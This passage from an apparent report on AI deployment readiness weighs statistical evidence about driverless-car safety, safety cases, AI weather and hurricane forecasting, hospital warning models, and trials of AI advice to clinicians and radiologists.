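*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

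This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars killed people at a rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that advantage, again with 95 per cent confidence. That would take more than 500 years.

The distances are much shorter for more common events. A company could show that its cars match the human rate for reported injuries by driving them 3.9 million miles without one, and the rate for reported crashes by driving them 1.6 million miles without one. It may therefore have good evidence about crashes long before it has any about deaths. Inferring the death rate from the crash rate would be risky, since a car that avoids many minor crashes might still make a rare, fatal mistake at high speed.

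Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to measure a death rate like the human one to within 20 per cent, and they assumed a fleet of 100 cars. Derek Jones objected to that assumption in 2025 on a mailing list for safety engineers. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to permit mass operation at all. Results from a fleet of 100,000 cars can show in retrospect that the cars were safe enough, but by then the public has borne the risk. Both questions apply to today's driverless services, since each expansion needs a decision before its own results are available.

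### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that conditions stay the same and that the system doesn't change. Real systems often violate all three. Strigini accepts that conditions don't normally stay the same, but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under ideal assumptions will do worse under realistic ones.

A test provides less evidence when failures are dependent. Suppose the grid tool makes 30,000 decisions in 104 days without an error. If all the decisions on a given day tend to succeed or fail together, because the weather and the state of the network hardly change, the test is closer to 104 trials than to 30,000. The upper bound on the error rate then rises from 0.01 per cent to about 3 per cent. Identical cars in a fleet can also fail together. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024)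 describes an early case in which a concert overloaded the mobile network and stranded a group of robotaxis on a street unrelated to the event.

If only 300 of the 30,000 decisions took place during storms, the bound for storms is 3/300, or 1 per cent. A utility in a stormier region would have to rely on that much weaker figure. The human record can also change. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a system that is safer than human drivers today may not be safer than them in the future.

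**Software updates.** A fix for one fault may introduce a worse one, so on a strict reading every update resets the count to zero. A grid tool that needs 104 days to collect its evidence would then never finish if its vendor updated it monthly. Srivastava proposes a less drastic rule. Each piece of evidence would record the exact configuration it came from, the parts of the system it depends on and an expiry date, and a change would cancel only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Nobody has yet validated the method. It should work well for a new screen layout or a replaced sensor, but retraining a model can alter its answer to any input, so very little of the old evidence may remain valid.

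### How a safety case adds to testing

If testing can't support the whole claim, a developer can combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes how judging whether automated driving is "safe enough" involves an argument as well as a number.

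Suppose a utility wants software to operate switches with nobody watching, and will accept less than one dangerous action in 10 million decisions. At one decision every five minutes, collecting the necessary 30 million clean decisions would take 285 years. Instead, the engineers divide the claim into parts. They run 30,000 tests without a dangerous command, which supports a rate below 1 in 10,000. Then they add independent protection, a separate checker with fixed rules that blocks any command that would overload a line. They give the checker 3,000 dangerous commands and it stops them all, which supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10 million, after only 33,000 tests. (Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in both together is at least 90 per cent.)

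This only works if the checker is equally good at catching the mistakes the software really makes. Suppose both use the same map of the network, and errors in the map cause 1 per cent of the dangerous commands. The checker will let all of those commands through, and the rate of dangerous actions will rise to about 1 in 900,000, eleven times the target, even though both sets of test results are accurate.

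Srivastava's formula for expected loss multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure causes harm despite the safeguards, and then by the average severity of that harm. To estimate the second probability, engineers have to test the safeguards on realistic failures, including ones that might also disable the safeguards.

Design constraints can reduce all three terms. The utility might let the software reach only one zone's switches, limit how many it can operate in an hour, and give the checker its own measurements. *Design for Validation*, which discusses the Airbus A320's computerised flight controls, recommends designing systems so that their reliability doesn't directly depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. In the switching example, one such quantity is the overlap between the software's errors and the checker's. A separate map would reduce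 the overlap but wouldn't prove that none remained.

The fallback needs its own evidence. A car that stops when its software cannot handle a situation may avoid a crash, but San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which early robotaxis interfered with its work, sometimes by stopping in the way. Koopman and Widen point out that safety arguments have often relied on a person to keep the equipment within its operating conditions, as when a pilot decides not to fly into extreme weather. Unsupervised software has to recognise those limits by itself and respond safely if conditions suddenly push it outside them.

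A common objection to safety cases is that a developer can build one to confirm a decision it has already made. The developer usually writes the argument, chooses much of the evidence and wants to sell the product. Koopman and Widen observe that under UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, whoever writes the safety case is also responsible for defining what "safe" means. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that counts as acceptable because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. That comparison is no evidence of safety if the organisation chose the threshold after seeing the score.

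The objection is sound, but it applies more to how people write safety cases than to the format. An organisation can fix its thresholds before testing and list in advance the results that would defeat its argument. It can also pay an independent reviewer to look for those results. A reviewer who is free to reject the case is probably more useful than any template. Srivastava's rules keep the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision separate, and forbid treating an unresolved question as safe. He also admits that a record can satisfy every rule without the system being safe.

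### Is beating the human record enough?

Even if we knew a system's failure rate exactly, we would still have to decide how low it must be. For driverless cars, an obvious standard is the current human record, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both United Nations Regulation 157 and the European Union's rules on automated driving use it as their baseline. Only the EU rules tie the comparison to the conditions in which the system will operate. This matters because a car that drives only on dry city streets shouldn't get credit for beating a human average that includes icy rural roads.

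People who would accept a system as soon as it beats the human record argue that waiting also kills. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared early and late introduction across 500 possible futures. In one future, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, the total is 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future that they examined, and in most of them it did so in the near term too. (Kalra's husband ran a company developing autonomous vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence on the work.)

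Most of the benefit comes from the later improvement. Per mile, a car that is 90 per cent safer prevents nine times as many deaths as one that is 10 per cent safer. This result depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If developers could learn nearly as quickly from simulation and supervised driving, waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths.

Supporters of early introduction must also show that the cars beat the human record, which is hardest when the advantage is small. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, demonstrating a 10 per cent lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving. For a car with half the human death rate, it would take between one and two billion. A rule of "just better than people" therefore sets developers a low bar, but it is extremely difficult to verify that a car has met it. Finally, supporters must show that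 the public would tolerate the deaths that still occur. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that people demand substantially greater safety from automated cars than from human drivers. One reason may be that most people rate their own driving as above average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't seem like an improvement to them. This evidence helps predict what the public will accept, but it can't show that the demand for greater safety is justified.

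A better argument for a margin is that every car in a fleet may share the same fault. A human driver who misjudges an articulated bus makes one mistake, but a software error can repeat it in every city on the same day. Clustering deaths in this way doesn't by itself raise the expected number, so advocates of a margin must show that clustered failures do extra damage, for example by blocking ambulances across a city, or that shared faults make the safety record less reliable. The second claim is easier to defend, because a thousand cars with the same fault provide much less independent evidence than a thousand cars with unrelated faults.

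Automated cars may also harm different people than human drivers do. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. It is also one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, which could explain some of the concentration. Suppose human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50 per cent. Requiring a wider safety margin on total deaths wouldn't necessarily help pedestrians. Advocates for pedestrians should ask for a separate limit on pedestrian deaths, and should show that the lives it protects justify the lives lost during any delay in deployment.

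The harm from a delay depends on the risk that people already face. Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as an example of a job in which people fail so often that even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the danger. A power grid that rarely fails has much less room for improvement, so its operator loses less by waiting for stronger evidence.

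## Is AI ready to forecast?

AI is ready for routine weather forecasting, although it predicts hurricanes' paths better than their strength. The evidence is weaker for forecasting electricity demand and illness in hospital patients, largely because feedback differs between these fields. A forecaster who predicts 30°C for tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether that was right, and the prediction can't change the temperature.

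### How a learned model forecasts the weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of physics to calculate how wind, temperature and pressure will change. A learned model instead uses a neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere, typically six hours ahead, from its recent state. It then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, and sixty six-hour steps make a 15-day forecast. Developers train the network on decades of past weather, adjusting it to reduce the gap between its predictions and what followed.

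The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI weather model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally since 25 February 2025. An ensemble version followed that July. It produces 51 slightly different forecasts, and the share in which an event occurs is an estimate of that event's probability.

AIFS still needs the physics-based model. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), models like AIFS mostly learn from ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They also start each forecast from the physics-based model's estimate of current conditions.

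ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI model, AIFS, has errors 5 to 15 per cent smaller than the physics model's for most variables, at ranges up to 15 days. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports an improvement of 10 to 15 per cent for temperature near the ground. The physics model has improved by about 1 per cent a year, so this gain equals a decade or more of progress at that rate. The AI ensemble also makes 10 to 20 per cent fewer large errors outside the tropics in a typical winter.

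AIFS does worse in mountainous areas. One likely reason is that it uses a 31-kilometre grid, while the physics model uses a 9-kilometre one, so a whole valley can be too small for AIFS to represent.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI weather models in December 2025. Its single-forecast model finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes and uses 0.3 per cent of the computing that the physics version needs, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The AI ensemble is only about as accurate as the physics ensemble, and NOAA also runs a hybrid of the two.

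### Trouble with changed inputs

AIFS performed very well at first, but then its forecasts began to show patches of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox". ECMWF had upgraded its physics system, which changed the soil moisture values that AIFS received at the start of each forecast. AIFS had learned a false relationship between soil moisture and rain, so the new values triggered the spurious rain. ECMWF corrected the inputs and retrained the model to give soil moisture less weight.

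The next upgrade caused a different problem. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that the first version of AIFS made temperature errors up to 20 per cent larger when it started from the new system's data. A 20 per cent increase would cancel its whole advantage over the physics model. This time ECMWF caught the problem in testing and trained the second version on samples of the new data, which removed the extra error except for a small effect in the Arctic.

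The AI model had not changed in either case, so a "ready" rating for AIFS has to specify the version of the system that supplies its inputs, and ECMWF has to retest the combination before each upgrade.

### Hurricanes

In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models in its operations, including one from Google DeepMind. After each season, it compares every forecast with the storm's actual path and wind speed. The table shows the average errors for 2025 from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), with track errors in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

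| Forecast | NHC official | DeepMind | European physics model | US global physics model | US specialised hurricane model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 107.1 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 180.2 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 85.4 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 159.1 | 163.1 |
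| Atlantic wind, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 16.2 |
| Atlantic wind, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 3 days | 10.5 | 12.9 | 20.3 | 17.1 | 13.8 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 5 days | 14.2 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

DeepMind's model had three-day track errors in the Atlantic that were 18 per cent smaller than the official forecast's and about half the US global model's. It had no such lead on wind speed, and the specialised hurricane model was clearly better at five days in the eastern Pacific.

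The Atlantic track rows cover 103 three-day forecasts and 59 five-day forecasts, but the effective sample is smaller. NHC issues a forecast every six hours, so many of these forecasts are for the same storm and tend to be accurate or inaccurate together. The comparison also leaves out the first few storms of the season, which came before DeepMind's model was available. The official column doesn't measure how well people forecast without AI, because NHC's forecasters could consult the AI models for much of the season.

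A second season gave similar results. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than NHC's, but its wind speed forecasts were only about as accurate as NHC's. The best wind forecasts came from a blend that weights several models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had only one hurricane all year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

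Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis in which the physics ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late, while DeepMind predicted the time to within a few hours, three days ahead. The analysis covers one storm and comes from a company whose founder had led the introduction of AI models at the National Hurricane Center.

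**Steadiness.** Someone planning an evacuation needs a forecast that is steady as well as accurate. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind had the lowest average track error, but its predicted track jumped from one run to the next, while NHC's moved gradually east. NHC deliberately gives up a little accuracy for this steadiness, because a county can't reverse an evacuation decision every six hours. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on Lowell's correct track sooner. But learned models aren't always jumpier. Haiden found that AIFS's forecasts of temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 kilometres were about 20 per cent less jumpy than the physics model's.

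**Strength.** Storm intensity is a more widespread weakness. NOAA's first AI model predicted it worse than the physics version did. ECMWF's did so badly that Local 10 reports negative skill. Skill compares a forecast's error with that of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Negative skill means that forecasters would have done better with a baseline that uses only the behaviour of past storms. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, but professional forecasters rely more on the ensemble.

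The most dangerous cases are storms whose winds strengthen by 30 knots or more within a day. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025. Freedman reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that some forecasters credit DeepMind's model with finally making these changes predictable. Cangialosi and colleagues found that NHC's official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models did from 2023 to 2025, but AI models were in use for only the last of those seasons. Neither piece of evidence is enough to show that the AI can forecast these storms alone.

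The director of the National Hurricane Center (NHC) told KJZZ in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that forecasters use a blend of the best models because each storm presents different problems. DeepMind's model became part of some of NHC's standard blends in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

### Record-breaking weather

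A common worry is that learned models will fail on events more extreme than any in their training data, but studies disagree on whether they do. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts work that favours AI with work by Zhang and colleagues, who found physics models better at predicting record heat, cold and wind.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the forecasts. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of 38°C tomorrow and a 10 per cent chance of 46°C, and the local record is 44°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will forecast the average, 38.8°C, which is well below the record. In a good ensemble of 50 forecasts, about five would be above 44°C. Anyone who scores only the single forecast will conclude that the method can't predict records. Scoring only the days when a record was broken is also misleading, since a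 model that predicted a record every day would get a perfect score.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) deals with the first problem by turning each model's single forecasts into probabilities before comparing them. Two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. This is compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found, because a model that always forecasts heatwaves as three degrees too cool still contains useful information. Somebody has to correct its forecasts before using them to issue warnings.

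The strongest evidence for AI comes from Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble, both with and without statistical corrections. The AI ensembles forecast extreme heat better in every region and at every lead time they considered, and missed fewer records. This largely answers the worry for heat over land, but the result doesn't cover record wind, cold or rain.

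### Electricity demand, wind and solar power

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that grid operators already use AI to predict changes in electricity supply and demand. ERCOT's hourly forecasts for batteries and large flexible consumers, described earlier, are one example. But an operator can't tell how much more accurate a tool is than the method it replaced just from knowing that another operator uses it.

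A utility can test an AI forecast fairly cheaply by running it alongside the old one for a year, but average error alone is not enough to judge it by. Suppose the old method is off by 500 megawatts every day, while the new one is off by 440 megawatts on 360 days and by 1,500 on the five coldest. The new method's average error is 9 per cent lower, but it fails on the days when the grid is most likely to run short. The utility needs a separate result for those days, and because one year provides only five of them, the test may take several winters.

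Better weather forecasts should help, particularly for wind farms. Over much of a turbine's range, power rises with roughly the cube of wind speed, so overestimating wind speed by 10 per cent means overestimating power by about 33 per cent. A fault in the weather model can therefore cause a proportionally larger error in the power forecast.

Demand has also become harder to predict from past patterns. Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's consumption depends on its computing work, not on the weather or the time of day. A model that has learned how a town's demand follows temperature could make large errors when a large data centre opens nearby.

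Many utilities lack the means to run these comparisons. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) observed in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* that many utilities avoid machine-learning projects such as energy forecasting because these projects need expertise, labelled data and computing power.

### Calibration, and when to act on a forecast

When a calibrated forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of rain, it should rain about one time in five. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks the calibration of its own forecasters, who estimate the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical storm. Their two-day probabilities for the Atlantic in 2025 were generally well calibrated. In the seven-day outlooks, storms formed more often than forecast when the stated chance was between 10 and 30 per cent.

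A forecast needs more than calibration to be useful. If it rains on 20 per cent of days in a town, a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell the wet days from the dry ones.

How much a calibration error matters depends on the decision. The rule from the wind farm example applies to any protective measure: act when the probability is greater than the cost divided by the loss avoided. Suppose a port can secure its cranes before a storm for $10,000, which would prevent $200,000 of damage:

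10,000 / 200,000 = 0.05

So the port should secure the cranes whenever the chance of a damaging storm is above 5 per cent. If securing them prevented only half the damage, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

Now suppose the model forecasts a 2 per cent chance of a damaging storm on days when the true chance is 8 per cent, so the port does nothing. In 1,000 such days, 80 storms cost it $16 million. Protection would have cost $10 million, so the calibration error has cost the port $6 million. If the model instead forecasts 8 per cent when the true chance is 2 per cent, the port spends $10 million to prevent $4 million of damage and is again $6 million worse off.

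The same port uses the same model to schedule maintenance. Postponing a job costs $10,000 and a storm during one costs $20,000, so the port should postpone only if the chance of a storm is above 50 per cent. It goes ahead whether the true chance is 2 or 8 per cent. The model may be ready for scheduling but not for storm warnings, even though both uses involve forecasting.

The port needs a lot of data to find out whether a forecast is reliable near its threshold. To estimate a frequency p to within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about this many independent forecasts:

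n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a frequency of 5 per cent with a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,825 forecasts, or five years of daily forecasts, even if every one is close to 5 per cent. A weather service can speed this up by pooling results from many places, although neighbouring places often share the same weather, so their results add less information.

### Illness in hospital patients

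Hospitals use similar models to predict which patients will deteriorate, and the early models performed poorly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model sold by Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, before outsiders had checked it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7 per cent of the stays. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an earlier version.

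More recent evidence is better. In 2025 Rossetti and colleagues reported a randomised trial of CONCERN, a warning system that searches nurses' records for signs that they are worried about a patient, such as extra checks. The trial covered 74 hospital units in two US health systems and more than 60,000 hospital stays. Where staff could see the warnings, patients' risk of death at any given time was about 36 per cent lower than under usual care. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25 per cent, perhaps because staff recognised more patients who needed it.

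The trial is much stronger evidence than an accuracy score because it measured what happened to patients. It supports using CONCERN on wards like those in the trial. The model depends on how nurses keep records, so a hospital where they do this differently may get different results. The trial also tested the warnings together with the staff's response, and how clinicians use AI advice is a separate question.

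It is harder for a hospital than for a weather service to keep checking its forecasts after the trial ends.

A sepsis forecast is harder to check than a temperature forecast, which can be compared with a thermometer reading at once. A hospital may establish who had sepsis only after patients leave, from laboratory results, prescriptions and billing codes. Doctors also disagree about what counts as sepsis, as Sokol and colleagues noted, so two hospitals can calculate different error rates from identical records.

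**Treatment.** Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30 per cent risk of sepsis, and treating them all early halves that risk. Only 15 develop sepsis, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk. If engineers then retrain it on these results, it will give similar patients a lower risk and may stop issuing alerts for them. Staff would treat fewer of them early, and the risk for those left untreated would return to 30 per cent. A hospital can avoid this by first running the model in a shadow trial, or by keeping some wards without alerts for comparison. Keeping wards without alerts becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives.

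The same model can produce a higher share of false alarms in a hospital where sepsis is rarer. In Michigan, where 7 per cent of patients developed sepsis, the model caught 33 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of other patients, or about eight alerts for each real case it caught. If the model had the same two rates in a hospital where 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis, staff would respond to roughly 25 alerts for each real case it catches.

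### Political and economic questions

Language models can also estimate the chance that a ceasefire will hold or that inflation will pass 3 per cent. Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

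In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, compared language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.5, so its result doesn't show that experts are still ahead.

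Even if AI matched human forecasters' scores on forecasting tests, that would justify only limited trust in it. Most questions in these tests are about events with plenty of precedent or data. A government that wants to know whether a particular crisis will lead to war has few comparable cases, and it may wait months for an outcome that tests only one forecast.

### Ratings

These ratings cover forecasts that a person reads and can disregard, not forecasts connected to an automatic action.

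| Forecast | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| General weather, up to 15 days | Ready | Physics system still supplies the starting data; developers retest before each upgrade; local checks in mountains |
| Hurricane track | Ready | One of several models that forecasters blend |
| Hurricane strength | Moderately ready | DeepMind's model only alongside specialised models and blends; ECMWF's AI ensemble is not ready until tests support a correction |
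| Record heat | Moderately ready | Ensembles only, with a check of calibration near the local warning threshold |
| Record wind, cold and rain | Moderately ready | Physics forecasts remain the main basis for warnings |
| Electricity demand, wind and solar power | Moderately ready | The utility has compared it with the old method, including on peak days, and keeps that method as a fallback |
| Deterioration in hospital | Moderately ready | A controlled trial supports the system; the hospital runs its own shadow trial and has staff free to respond |
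| Sepsis, using a model with no local test | Not ready | Shadow trials only |
| Political and economic events, using language models | Moderately ready | One estimate among several, on types of question where the model has a scored record |

The electricity rating is the most likely to be too cautious for a particular buyer. A utility with several years of its own results, including separate figures for its worst days, could reasonably rate its forecast ready.

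## Is AI ready to advise people who make the decisions?

AI is ready to advise radiologists in breast screening programmes like Sweden's. Most other AI advice still needs safeguards, and in one careful test, such advice barely improved decisions. Advice affects outcomes only through the person who receives it, so its readiness rating depends on whether people make better decisions with it than without it, and on how often they notice when it is wrong.

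An AI tool can improve people's decisions even if they catch none of its errors. Suppose a tool gives the right diagnosis in 98 per cent of cases, and doctors working alone are right in 90 per cent. If the doctors accept everything the tool suggests, they will also be right in 98 per cent of cases, but they will repeat all its errors. The hospital would get the same results from the tool alone, and the doctors wouldn't protect patients when a change in the tool's inputs caused more errors.

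### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

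To compare such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On this measure, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. So the AI usually helped people, but on average it would have been better to leave the whole task to the stronger of the two. Where law or safety rules out leaving the task to the AI, the comparison with people alone matters more.

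The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, which would mean that the people who most need advice are the least able to check it.

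Researchers have put a lot of effort into showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but on average neither made a significant difference.

These are averages over very different experiments, many of them with students or online workers, and all of the experiments predate current models. A trial with doctors and a language model gave a similar result, though. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, according to a later summary of the trial. The physicians had excellent advice available and made little use of it. (Somebody had already gathered the facts and written them up for the model, which is a large part of a doctor's work.)

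### Breast screening

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas. Its score determined the number of readers without anyone's approval, but at least one radiologist read every scan.

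The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI screening if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase, and they narrowly did. The trial supports the claim that AI screening misses about as few cancers as standard screening, but it does not establish the reduction in AusDoc's headline.

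Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. It can rise because screening misses fewer cancers, or because radiologists find extra ones that would not have surfaced within two years. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 1.4, while interval cancers, which surface between screenings, fell by only 0.2. Some of the extra cancers would probably have become dangerous later, so finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. Data on deaths would help to show how many of the extra cancers belong to each group, but the published outcomes do not include them.

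Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 per cent reduction in radiologists' reading work. A programme short of radiologists has good reason to adopt AI that saves this much work and is equally safe, even if it doesn't reduce missed cancers.

The trial did not directly test whether radiologists catch the software's mistakes. A radiologist may well look less carefully at a scan with a low score, but the count of interval cancers includes cancers missed in that way. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the highlighted areas did not noticeably increase false alarms.

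### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built a tool, AI Consult, on GPT-4o. When a clinician finishes filling in an important part of a patient's record, the model checks it. A green tick means the check found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still reject the advice.

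*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda, with and without an AI tool to advise the clinician. Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which ones involved AI. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and employed several of the authors.

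Patients in the AI group didn't clearly do better. When staff telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they weren't feeling better. Chance could explain the difference, and Penda had this information for fewer than four visits in ten.

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a stricter test of nearly the same tool, a randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues titled *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

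Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent of 4,654 in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients came from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients and 9 per cent of the other group's.

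The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool may help a little but is unlikely to help a lot within two weeks. When experts reviewed 2,000 records, however, the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74 per cent higher in the AI group, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71 per cent higher.

### Better notes or better care?

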